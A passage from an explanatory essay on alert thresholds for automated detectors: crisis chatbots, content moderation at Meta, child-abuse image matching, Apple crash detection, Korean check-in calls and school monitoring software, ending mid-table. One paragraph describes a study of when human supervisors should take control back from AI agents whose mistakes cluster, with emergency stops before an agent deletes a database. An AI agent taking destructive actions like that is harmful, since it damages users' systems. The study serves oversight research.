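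Monitoring systems can also flag harmless content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an early version of a chatbot safety filter for which only the harmful half of the training examples had been translated. The filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

There is little evidence from real crisis calls. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) compares a model given the calls in Arabic with one given machine translations into English. The English model flagged 16 of the 18 high-risk calls and 6 of the 42 others, while the Arabic model flagged 12 and 3. Using a lower threshold on a single model would also catch more high-risk calls and raise more false alarms, and with only 18 high-risk calls, the difference could easily be due to chance.

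A company can check its threshold by having reviewers label a sample of the cases that score just above it. If the threshold is 17%, about 17 of every 100 sampled cases should be real. The threshold for the gentlest handoff is the hardest to check, because at 0.5% a sample of 1,000 should contain only about five real cases, too few to tell 0.5% from 0.3% or 0.8%.

### Whether to ask one more question

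A chatbot that is unsure about a user can ask another question before handing over the case. Doctors face the same choice when they consider ordering another test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two limits on the probability of disease. The doctor should do nothing below the lower limit, treat at once above the upper one, and test only in between.

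Suppose the chatbot asks whether the user plans to act tonight, and 80% of people in danger would say yes, compared with 10% of everyone else. With the police threshold at 17%, the answer can change the decision only if the probability of danger before the question is between about 2% and 47%. If the probability is lower than that, even a yes leaves it under 17%, and if it is higher, even a no leaves it above 17%.

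The delay can also make help less effective. Suppose, as before, that reaching one person in danger is worth five needless visits, and that 100 users each have a 30% chance of being in danger. If the police go at once, they reach 30 people in danger and make 70 needless visits, for a net value of 150 − 70 = 80. If the chatbot asks first and sends them only to users who say yes, they reach 24 and make 7 needless visits, for a net value of 120 − 7 = 113. Asking first is better unless the wait makes the help more than about 27% less effective. It might for someone who has already taken an overdose, but a short wait makes almost no difference for someone with a plan for next week.

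The estimate that 80% would say yes is generous, given how many people hide suicidal thoughts. The policy also needs a time limit, because a user who doesn't answer may have left for dinner or lost consciousness.

With AI agents, the decision comes up repeatedly during a task. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model a supervisor who can take control from an agent, decide how closely to check its work, and later hand control back. They argue that an agent's mistakes tend to cluster. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing output may then lead to more mistakes. In records of coding sessions, a statistical model that took recent mistakes into account predicted later ones better than a model that ignored them, although the comparison covered only 52 mistakes.

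In one simulation, each mistake temporarily makes others more likely, with an effect that fades over time. A policy trained to respond to the history of mistakes did better than leaving either the AI or the human in charge throughout. In runs that began with the AI in charge, the human held control 46% of the time at the baseline settings, 74% when mistakes triggered each other 1.5 times as strongly, and less than 1% when they did so half as strongly. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times the baseline cut the human's share from 76% to 14%. With higher switching costs, the system tended to leave control with whoever had started.

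The costs in the simulation are invented, so only the direction of these effects is informative. They suggest lowering the threshold for human review after a recent mistake. They also suggest handing control back at a lower level of risk than the one that justified taking it, so that control doesn't pass back and forth. The model assumes that the supervisor notices mistakes promptly, and it leaves out emergency stops, such as the immediate stop needed when an agent is about to delete a database.

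### Objections to weighing costs

B and C are hard to measure. *Decision curve analysis revisited* says the ratio between them is typically subjective, and *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* reports that researchers have not agreed where to set the threshold for suicide prediction. But a company that picks a threshold commits itself to a ratio, even if it refuses to estimate B or C. As Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg explain, a threshold of 10% treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, while the conventional threshold of 50% treats them as equally bad. In *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026), a model using the 50% threshold predicted almost no cases of help-seeking within a year. With the threshold at 6%, the share of users who went on to seek help, the model found most of those users but also raised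 many false alarms.

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way to compare policies without settling on one ratio. The method calculates each policy's net benefit, which is the number of real alerts minus the number of false alarms multiplied by C/B, and repeats this for a range of thresholds. For the invented chatbot, the daily figures at the two thresholds used above are:

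| Policy | Net benefit at 0.5% (counsellor) | Net benefit at 17% (police) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Stricter setting | 345 | 150 |
| Original setting | 400 | −1,549 |
| Hand over everybody | about −4,500 | −199,400 |

Sending police at the original setting would be far worse than never sending them. Of these four policies, the original setting is best for any threshold from 0.005% to 1.1%, and the stricter one is best from 1.1% to 26%. Two managers who disagree about whether reaching one person is worth 100 unwanted conversations or 1,000 can therefore agree on the original setting. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues reached a similar result for prostate biopsies in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (2008). They thought most men would want a biopsy once their risk of cancer reached some level between 10% and 40%. Throughout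 that range, using their statistical model to decide who gets a biopsy did better than giving one to every man or to none.

A decision curve cannot determine the threshold, and Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg call the belief that it can a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding". If reasonable people put the threshold for messaging a friend anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, the crossing point at 1.1% falls within that range, and someone still has to choose the threshold.

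The benefits and harms of a threshold can also fall on different people. In the biopsy example, the same man bears the risk of a missed cancer and the pain of a needless biopsy, so it makes sense to ask him how he weighs them. On the chatbot, the person in danger gains from a lower threshold, while 9,995 others bear the false alarms and the company pays the reviewers. Adding everything up hides this imbalance, as well as whether the false alarms fall mostly on groups for whom a police visit is especially dangerous. Calculating the net benefit separately for each group would show the imbalance, but not how much of it is fair. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors and patients tend to value outcomes differently, and that the patients' views ultimately matter more. A service could ask its users in advance which handoffs they would want, though they may want something different in a crisis.

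People who regard privacy as a right object to weighing intrusions against benefits at all. If a large enough benefit can outweigh any number of intrusions, a company could justify reading everyone's conversations. Fixed rules that no score overrides, such as never sending a relative the transcript, can partly accommodate this objection. Similarly, the 988 Lifeline's policy on sending help against a caller's wishes depends on whether the caller can or will act to stay safe. Fixed rules can also require a handoff. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes writing an AI system's rules in a form that software can enforce. In its example of a medical triage assistant, any "red flag" symptom sends the case to a person, and the assistant may never issue a diagnosis or a prescription, however high its confidence.

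Fixed rules don't remove the uncertainty, because software or a person still has to recognise the red flag and can get it wrong. An emergency exception to the right to privacy also requires a threshold, because the company must decide how sure it has to be that there is an emergency.

### A 90% precision target

Mavračić's triage example also sets a target for precision. Over 30 days, clinicians should judge 90% of the assistant's escalations to have been warranted. If 90% were the threshold for escalating a single case, C/(B + C) would be 0.9, so C would be nine times B. The assistant would be treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss, which is hard to defend when a false alarm takes a few minutes of a clinician's time and a miss could be a heart attack.

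This reading is too harsh. The target is an average, so the threshold can be much lower, as in the ovarian cancer example, which had 64% precision with a 6% threshold. A clinician may also judge an escalation warranted even though the patient turned out to be fine, in which case the target can be met even if far fewer than 90% of the escalated patients are seriously ill.

The target still creates a bad incentive. The example's other rules escalate any case where the assistant's confidence is below 0.8 or a vital sign is missing, and many of those patients will be fine. If clinicians call these escalations unwarranted, the easiest way to meet the target is to loosen the rules that protect patients. The example's only other performance target is for how quickly a clinician reviews a case, so neither target measures how many cases the assistant should have escalated but didn't.

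To achieve 90% precision at 70% sensitivity, the hypothetical chatbot's detector could raise only 39 false alarms a day among 999,500 harmless conversations. A company that couldn't build such a detector could still reach 90% precision by flagging only the most blatant cases, but precision does not measure how many people in danger it would no longer flag.

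## Sorting cases into act, review and leave: content moderation

Software on a social media platform can remove a post by itself, so the platform needs two thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the upper threshold, reviewers judge those in the middle band, and posts below the lower threshold stay up. Facebook has worked roughly this way for years. King and Gotimer (2020) explained in *How We Review Content* that the company's software may remove a post that almost certainly breaks the rules, and that it ranks less certain ones for reviewers.

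### Chow's rule

The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out where to put the two thresholds in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rules, and suppose that a wrong decision costs 1 and a review costs c. Removing the post has an expected cost of 1 − p, since that is the chance that the removal is wrong. Leaving it up has an expected cost of p. A review costs c whatever the post is. The cheapest choice is therefore to:

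- remove the post if p > 1 − c
- review it if p is between c and 1 − c
- leave it up if p < c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of c = 0.2, which means a review is a fifth as bad as a mistake. With that value, the software acts alone on posts that it rates more than 80% likely to break the rules, leaves up those below 20%, and sends the rest to a reviewer. It doesn't need an exact probability, because posts at 88% and 96% get the same treatment. If a review were more than half as bad as a mistake, no posts would go to review.

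Suppose a calibrated detector sorts 10,000 posts into six groups:

| Probability of breaking the rules | Posts | Posts that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 90 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 |
| 99% | 100 | 99 |

If reviewers are always right, widening the middle band has these effects:

| Middle band | Posts reviewed | Harmless posts removed | Rule-breaking posts left up | Total mistakes |
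|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (remove above 50%) | 0 | 71 | 190 | 261 |
| 20% to 80% | 400 | 11 | 130 | 141 |
| 5% to 95% | 900 | 1 | 90 | 91 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first 400 reviews prevent 120 mistakes, or one for every 3.3 reviews. The next 500 prevent one for every ten, and the last 9,100 prevent one for every hundred. If preventing a mistake justifies at most five reviews, only the first 400 are worth doing.

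Real reviewers make mistakes. If they got a tenth of cases wrong, the cost of a review would rise from 0.2 to 0.3, and the review band would shrink to between 30% and 70%. The thresholds also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as in the earlier cost rule. If reviewers made no mistakes but leaving up a threat were ten times as bad as removing a harmless post, the lower threshold would fall from 20% to 2% and the upper one would stay at 80%. A platform therefore needs a different review band for threats than for spam.

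Like the cost rule, Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. When the estimates are far off, Fumera and colleagues proposed using a separate threshold for each class, according to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010).

### Ordering the review queue

When more posts need review than reviewers can get through, the order of the queue determines which ones a person sees. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ranks posts by how much harm they could do, how quickly they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules (Meta, 2024). Before Meta ranked posts this way, its reviewers spent most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of which were mild or clearly harmless.

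A simple way to combine probability, harm per view and expected views is to multiply them. Suppose one post is 90% likely to be a petty insult and will get 100 more views, and another is 20% likely to be a call to violence and will get 50,000. If a call to violence does 20 times as much harm per view as an insult, the first post scores 90 and the second 200,000. The second post should get priority, even though it is probably not a call to violence.

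Ranking by spread works badly when the harm falls on one person. A suicidal post or a cruel message about a schoolchild may have only thirty readers. Meta gives suicide high priority because of its severity, but the cruel message could wait a long time. King and Gotimer acknowledged that reviewers would become less likely to see reports of milder violations that were not spreading. A post that never reaches the front of the queue stays up, just as if it had scored below the lower threshold.

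### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta decided to remove fewer posts automatically. Its software would keep searching for severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, but for milder ones Meta would generally wait for a user to report the post. It would also require much more confidence before removing a post. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that scanning for every kind of violation had produced "too many mistakes" (quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*). In announcing the change, he estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong.

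The digital rights group EFF welcomed the admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, objected that user reports are generally less reliable than automated enforcement because they depend on individual judgement and people use the reporting tools inconsistently. A hateful post in a group whose members all agree with it may never be reported. The Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence.

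Meta's enforcement mistakes fell, by its own count. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company had halved its mistakes in the United States, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, a precision of more than 90% for removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, precision had reached about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

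Meta also removed fewer posts for hateful conduct, taking down 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier. The Danish paper *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites an analysis by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025.

Like the invented chatbot's stricter setting, a higher upper threshold reduces mistakes and removals without improving the detector, but it leaves more harmful content up. Meta estimates how much stays up by measuring prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules, and reports that prevalence has stayed steady in most areas. In late 2025 it recorded increases in nudity and graphic violence on both platforms and in bullying on Facebook, but attributed them largely to changes in how its reviewers label the samples. Graphic violence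 on Facebook then fell to about 0.15% of views by the end of 2025 and rose to about 0.20% by mid-2026, which Meta attributed to events in the news.

We can't tell from these figures whether users now see more harmful material. Measured prevalence changes when Meta retrains its labellers, so it is unreliable for tracking small changes over time. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, so some posts that would have counted towards prevalence in 2024 no longer do.

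### Error and appeal figures in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions and requires platforms to publish the results. The figures below cover removals in the EU from January to June 2025 and come from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Share removed automatically | Complaints | Posts restored, as a share of complaints |
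|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% | 389,031 | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 396,344 | 55% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 377,837 | 77% | 55,618 | 46% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 312,166 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |
| All, including other reasons | 23,800,120 | 81% | 2,253,559 | 35% |

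Software removes almost all spam, while people make most of the decisions about bullying and threats, where context matters more. Reversal rates are lower for bullying and threats, but that doesn't prove people make fewer mistakes. It may be easier to show on appeal that a photo contains no nudity than that an insult was a joke.

Other figures on how often platforms err vary widely. Meta later restored 4.1% of the content it had acted on automatically across Facebook and Instagram. Across all platforms, users had won 30% of 165 million appeals since the Digital Services Act took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content,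 according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. Those cases made up only 28% of its decisions. In the other 72%, the platform didn't supply the content and the user won by default. Counting those defaults as platform errors would raise the figure to 88%.

None of these percentages is an error rate. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal 40 of the wrong removals and 60 of the 900 correct ones. The platform restores 32 of the wrongly removed posts and, by mistake, 3 of the others. It has then granted 35% of appeals and reversed 3.5% of removals, which is close to Facebook's figures, but 10% of its removals were wrong.

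The same appeals could also come from a platform with a much lower or much higher error rate. If every wronged user had appealed, the 40 reversals would be the only mistakes, and the error rate would be 4%. If only one in ten had appealed, there would be 400 mistakes and the error rate would be 40%. Nobody can calculate the error rate from reversals without knowing what share of wronged users appeal. A single reversal shows only that a second decision differed from the first, and the second may be the wrong one.

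This also makes languages hard to compare. For Facebook posts, the share of automatic actions that Meta later reversed ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. The rate may be higher for Italian than for English because the software is worse at Italian or because Italian users complain more.

Appeals against decisions to leave a post up have the same weakness. When users complained that Facebook had rejected their reports, it removed the post about 10% of the time. Appeals Centre Europe sided with the user in 63% of such disputes it reviewed. Much of the gap may come from selection, because people and organisations that go to an outside body probably have stronger cases.

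A random sample of removed posts gives a better estimate. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how staff label such a sample, sometimes with two people judging each post and a third breaking ties. The resulting precision of about 90% implies that about one removal in ten is wrong. That is roughly three times the share of removals that Facebook restored after complaints in the EU. The two figures cover different regions and periods, but the gap suggests that most wrongly removed posts stay down. The labellers work for Meta and apply Meta's rules, so the sample can't show whether an outsider would agree with them.

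### AI in the middle band

Until recently, a post in the middle band went to a person. Meta is now giving much of that work to large language models. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), Meta promised to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where the new systems consistently did better than the existing ones. People would still make the most complex decisions, including the final ruling when a user appeals against losing an account.

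By June 2026, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The 90% in that title is a year-end target for some types of content, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation. Meta says that in its tests the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations.

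Meta employees gave the Guardian a worse account in November, saying that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and that wronged users now find it harder to reach someone who can help (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). In a Guardian passage quoted by Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

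Both accounts could be accurate. Meta's figures are averages, and a model can beat people on average while doing worse on satire or in a particular language. Meta's strongest published results are for scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, where offenders tend to repeat themselves. The employees' complaints are also partly about staffing, which a test of the models doesn't measure. Meta's latest precision figures don't cover anything after June.

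Replacing reviewers also removes a check. A reviewer helps most when they make different mistakes from the detector, and a language model may misclassify the same joke that the detector did. Software errors can also affect many posts at once. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug at the end of 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of posts that Meta wrongly removed.

### Known and new images of child abuse

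One way platforms look for images of child sexual abuse is by matching uploads against known images. Software computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded image and compares it with a list of fingerprints from images that people have already identified as abuse. It also catches near-identical copies, but it can't find images that aren't on the list. Because someone has already judged the original, matching produces few false alarms, although if a harmless picture were listed by mistake, the software would flag every copy of it.

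A classifier estimates from an image's contents whether it shows abuse, so it can find new images and children whose abuse nobody has yet discovered. But like any detector of something rare, it can flag many innocent images for each abusive one, and the same picture can be abusive or innocent depending on why someone took it. On Facebook in the EU, Meta restored 25,689 posts after complaints about removals for child exploitation, abuse and nudity. That category covers more than abuse images, and some of the restored posts may have been ordinary family photos.

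In August 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on a father wrongly reported for child abuse. In February 2021 the father, who lived in San Francisco and whom Hill called Mark, noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photos before a video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them and a Google reviewer agreed that they showed abuse. Google closed Mark's account and reported him to the national clearinghouse for such cases, and the San Francisco police opened an investigation.

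The police obtained warrants for Mark's messages, searches, location history and photos, and concluded that no crime had occurred. Google refused to restore the account even after Mark sent it the police report. He lost his email, his contacts, years of family photos and his phone number.

The human review failed because the reviewer had much the same evidence as the classifier. Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos, which means they had looked for a medical explanation, but the information that cleared Mark was outside the images. Reading a user's messages before making a report would give reviewers that context, but it would intrude much further on the user's privacy. Asking the user for an explanation would alert a real abuser, who could then destroy evidence.

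American law also encourages companies to report. They must report apparent abuse images they find and can be fined if they knowingly fail to. A mistaken report made in good faith carries little legal risk for them, though it adds to the load on an overstretched reporting system.

Closing an account permanently is a separate decision from making a report, and it can wait for more evidence. Google could have suspended Mark's account while the police investigated, kept his data, and reopened the case when they cleared him. An outside appeal would be another safeguard, but Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about child abuse material. It does cover account suspensions, but platforms had supplied the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible suspension cases.

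## Confirming an alarm before sending help: welfare-check systems

A welfare-check system can usually ask the person whether they need help before it contacts anyone, whereas Google could not safely ask Mark about his photos. Asking is safer here because someone who has fallen in the kitchen usually wants help. The decision is harder when nobody answers, because the person may be unconscious or may just have left the phone in another room.

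### How a watch or phone calls for help

When an Apple Watch detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and shows an alert that they can dismiss or use to call the emergency services. According to Apple, if the wearer does neither but is moving, the watch waits and does not call. If they stay still for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown with an increasingly loud alert. It then phones the emergency services, plays a recorded message giving the location, and notifies the wearer's emergency contacts.

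Crash Detection, which works on recent iPhones as well as watches, is quicker. Apple describes a 10-second alert followed by a 30-second countdown, during which the phone sounds a whooping alarm, vibrates and flashes its lights. If the owner still hasn't responded, the device calls emergency services.

Apple's features call for help when a badly hurt person does nothing, whereas a pendant alarm requires the person to act. Apple's design makes sense because, in the study of people over 90 who fell while alone, most of those with a call alarm didn't use it. But if an unhurt person doesn't notice the alert, the device makes a false emergency call. The watch's movement check prevents some of these calls, but it can also cause the watch to miss real emergencies. If a wearer with a broken hip is trying to crawl to the door, the watch detects movement and won't call unless they tap the screen.

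Silence after an alert is stronger evidence of an emergency when people who are fine usually answer. Suppose that 1% of crash alerts are real and that 90% of badly hurt people can't respond. In a car, an unhurt driver will nearly always hear the alarm, so perhaps only 5% fail to cancel it. Silence then raises the probability of a real emergency from 1% to 15%. On a ski slope, with the phone under several layers of clothing, perhaps 60% of unhurt people fail to cancel the alarm, so silence raises the probability only to 1.5%.

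The same reasoning applies to the invented chatbot. Suppose it asks each of its 10,445 flagged users whether they are safe, and 60% of those in danger don't reply, compared with 40% of the others. Those who don't reply include 270 people in danger and 3,998 who are fine, so the probability that a user is in danger rises from 4.3% to 6.3% if they don't reply. That is well above the 0.5% threshold for a counsellor and far below the 17% threshold for the police.

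### False calls from the ski slopes

Apple introduced Crash Detection in 2022, and that winter skiers' phones began calling 911. Over one December weekend, dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated crash calls from the county's four ski areas, none of which involved an emergency, according to KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023). Nearby Pitkin County was getting 15 to 20 such calls a day, and Grand County was getting 20 to 30.

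Small dispatch centres had little capacity to spare. Pitkin County usually had one or two people answering 911 calls, and they sometimes put existing emergency calls on hold to take the automated ones. In Cook County, Minnesota, dispatchers worked alone and were also responsible for the jail's inmates. An official there told Fox Business that staff had spent nearly 30 hours on false calls.

Dispatchers tried to confirm the alarms by ringing back, but the head of Summit County's 911 centre told the Denver Gazette that many owners never answered. Those who did were often skiing happily and apologised.

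Counties responded differently to an unanswered call. In Summit County, a deputy asked the ski patrol to check the location. In Grand County, dispatchers often decided from the call itself that there was no emergency, and called back only if something else suggested trouble. Summit's caution takes up staff time but is understandable, because even after 71 false alarms in a row, up to about 4% of such calls could statistically still be real. In Vail, where police were getting about 20 automated calls a day, two phones called at the same moment because their owners had been in a car crash.

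Apple told Summit County's sheriff that it had completed an update to reduce the calls, but the sheriff saw no change. By February 2023, ski resorts were putting up signs asking visitors to update their software or switch the feature off (Android Authority, 2023). In May 2024, Apple's support page still listed a ten-second alert followed by a ten-second countdown, so the call went out after 20 seconds. Apple has since lengthened the countdown, and the call now goes out after 40 seconds.

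Those extra 20 seconds make little difference to an injured driver if the ambulance takes several minutes to arrive. They also give an unhurt owner twice as long to cancel. However, a skier who hasn't felt the phone vibrating after 20 seconds may not feel it after 40 either. Adding the movement check from Fall Detection might prevent more false calls, since most skiers who fall get up and carry on. But it would also delay help for a dazed driver walking around near a wrecked car.

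The counties' figures predate the longer countdown, so they can't be used to judge how well it works. Crash Detection remains on by default, and in September 2025 the Livermore Fire District's website still described false crash calls as a strain on its crews.

### Calling older people who live alone

In a check-in call, the system asks how the person is before there is any sign of danger. Talking Buddy, which its maker Naver calls CareCall, began as a tool for monitoring people exposed to COVID-19. It phoned them twice a day with yes-or-no questions about fever and breathing. *CareCall* (2020) reported a false-positive rate of 0.9% and one missed case in a three-month trial. Today's calls are open-ended conversations, which reveal more than a question about fever but are much harder for software to interpret.

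A worrying answer can lead to a visit. When one user mentioned discomfort from a broken rib, the words "pain around the chest" appeared in red on a social worker's screen, The Star reported. In Suncheon, a welfare officer noticed signs of illness in a call, went to the person's home and found that they needed emergency treatment for cirrhosis, according to *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half* in Asia Economy.

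The South Korean health ministry's 2026 guidelines on preventing lonely deaths, published on Gyeongnam Province's website, give the city of Gwangju's procedure as an example. Software phones each person at a set time once a week, an official checks all the results, and a neighbourhood welfare officer follows up on unanswered calls.

A weekly call is too infrequent to catch most emergencies. Someone who collapses an hour after the call could lie there for almost a week before missing the next one. Another example in the guidelines is an app that alerts a relative when nobody has touched the phone for 12 hours, a period the user can change. Twelve hours is still far too long for someone lying on the floor with a broken hip, so neither service can replace a fall detector.

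Calling again is an easy way to find out more. ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* describes a randomised trial of a similar service from SK Telecom, in which the software retries an unanswered call up to three times. If a healthy person missed a fifth of calls at random, they would miss all four attempts about one time in 600. In practice, someone who has gone to the market without their phone will miss all four if they come within the hour, so it makes sense to space the calls out.

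Some people never answer welfare-check calls. Choi, Khor and colleagues, in *Who is left behind?* (2026), followed 2,990 people in rural Jeongeup who had agreed to use CareCall. Over three months, each person received 12 or 13 calls, about one a week, and 11.2% of them, about 335 people, answered none. If every missed call led to a visit, this group would need about 335 visits a week.

People with lower incomes or more difficulty with everyday tasks were more likely never to answer, so a service that dropped users who never answer would lose some of the people who need it most. The health ministry's guidelines also treat being impossible to reach as a sign of the highest risk. But when someone has never answered, another missed call adds almost no information. A visit to find out why and arrange another way of checking on them would be more useful than a weekly alarm.

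When someone nearly always answers, a single missed call is unusual enough to justify a quick response. Older participants, those living alone and those with more symptoms of depression answered more reliably, so silence from them is a stronger warning sign. A professional caregiver quoted in *Welzijn.AI* (2025) suggested a rule based on one person's routine. In the caregiver's example, a woman who usually goes out for about an hour comes home late, and her care robot asks whether she fell. The system warns a contact after two to three hours.

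Answered calls also create work for staff. Madrid's pilot of a similar service made more than 5,000 calls and completed just over 2,000 conversations, and 646 people asked the city for follow-up, according to ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026). About a third of the completed conversations therefore led to a follow-up request.

### Does CareCall prevent deaths?

In the most ambitious evaluation, published by Naver (2026), Yonsei University researchers compared 43 districts that had adopted CareCall with 43 similar ones that hadn't, before and after its introduction. Emergency room visits by people aged 60 and over fell by 9.2% relative to the other districts. Solitary deaths rose 44.2% less in provinces that adopted CareCall, but that comparison covered only two adopting provinces and two others, so an unusual year in one of them could change the result.

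CareCall is unlikely to explain the whole 9.2%. It had about 30,000 users in August 2024, in a country with roughly ten million people over 65. Even if no user had gone to an emergency room, visits in the whole age group would hardly have fallen by 9%. After adjusting for the small number of users, the researchers credit CareCall with preventing visits by only about 48 people a year.

The report also puts the service's social value at 14.4 billion won across the institutions surveyed, based on their staff's answers. Suicide prevention accounts for about half of that. The researchers multiplied the number of suicide risks CareCall detected by the full social cost of a suicide, which amounts to counting every alert as a death prevented. Most people at risk of suicide do not die by suicide, and some may die despite an alert.

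Staff saved little time. At the hourly wage the researchers used, the time saved on routine phone calls came to about 870 hours across all the institutions, and some reported more work.

### Schools that monitor students' accounts

School monitoring software usually skips the confirmation step. Programs such as Gaggle, Lightspeed Alert and GoGuardian Beacon scan what American students write on school accounts and devices. When they detect signs of self-harm or violence, they alert school officials and sometimes the police. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (2025) cites a survey in which nine in ten secondary school teachers said their school used some kind of online monitoring.

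The companies rarely publish how often their alerts are wrong. For the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be nonissues, including more than 200 set off by homework.

That leaves more than a third of the alerts that officials thought worth attention, a much higher share than the hypothetical chatbot's 4.3%. But the two figures measure different things, since an alert can deserve a conversation with a school counsellor even when no one is in imminent danger. The records also can't show how many students in danger Gaggle missed.

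In Lawrence, the software sometimes acted before anyone had checked. It flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity and deleted them from the students' accounts. The principal's office called the students in, and those with copies on their own devices could show that the pictures were harmless. If nobody had kept a copy, the deletion would have removed the best evidence of the mistake.

False alarms do much more harm when the police respond. In Tennessee in 2023, friends teased a 13-year-old girl for looking "Mexican", and she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged it, and the police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the message as a "teachable moment". But Tennessee law requires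 schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves little time to ask what a student meant.

In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. About one in seven led the authorities to hospitalise a student involuntarily, for a total of 72 cases. Some of these students may have been in serious danger, but the count alone can't show how many, or how many would have accepted help voluntarily.

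The time of day affects who can respond. At eleven at night, the school is empty, so unless the district or the software company has someone on call, the alert either waits until morning or goes to the police, who probably know nothing about the student.

No independent research has corroborated monitoring companies' claims that they have saved thousands of lives, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which cites the Associated Press. School officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Some of those alerts may well have saved a student, but counting the alerts as lives saved repeats the mistake in Naver's calculation, because nobody knows what would have happened without them.

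RAND described its 2023 study, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, as a preliminary examination. According to K-12 Dive, the study drew on interviews with parents, advocates and school staff, and found that the software was potentially useful but that its accuracy had been little studied. Later research has not filled the gap. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* analyses the companies' websites and *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity* surveys opinions, but neither measures whether monitoring reduces self-harm. A more informative study would compare hospital visits for self-harm in districts that adopted the software at different times, though it would need a very large number of students.

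Alongside, a wellness chatbot for students, checks an alarm with the student before the system notifies school staff. When its detector flags a message, the chatbot tells the student it is concerned and asks whether it has understood correctly, according to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*. If the student confirms a severe risk, the system notifies school staff while the chatbot asks standard questions about how severe the risk is, refers the student to a hotline and helps them write a safety plan. If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours.

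The review after a "no" is important because suicidal people often hide their thoughts, but it means that asking doesn't spare the clinicians much reading. Asking mainly helps by alerting staff at once to the students who say yes. A student in danger who says no could still face a delay of a full day.

### Consent, cancellation and notice

| | Did the person agree? | Can they cancel the alarm? | Do they learn of the handoff? |
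|---|---|---|---|
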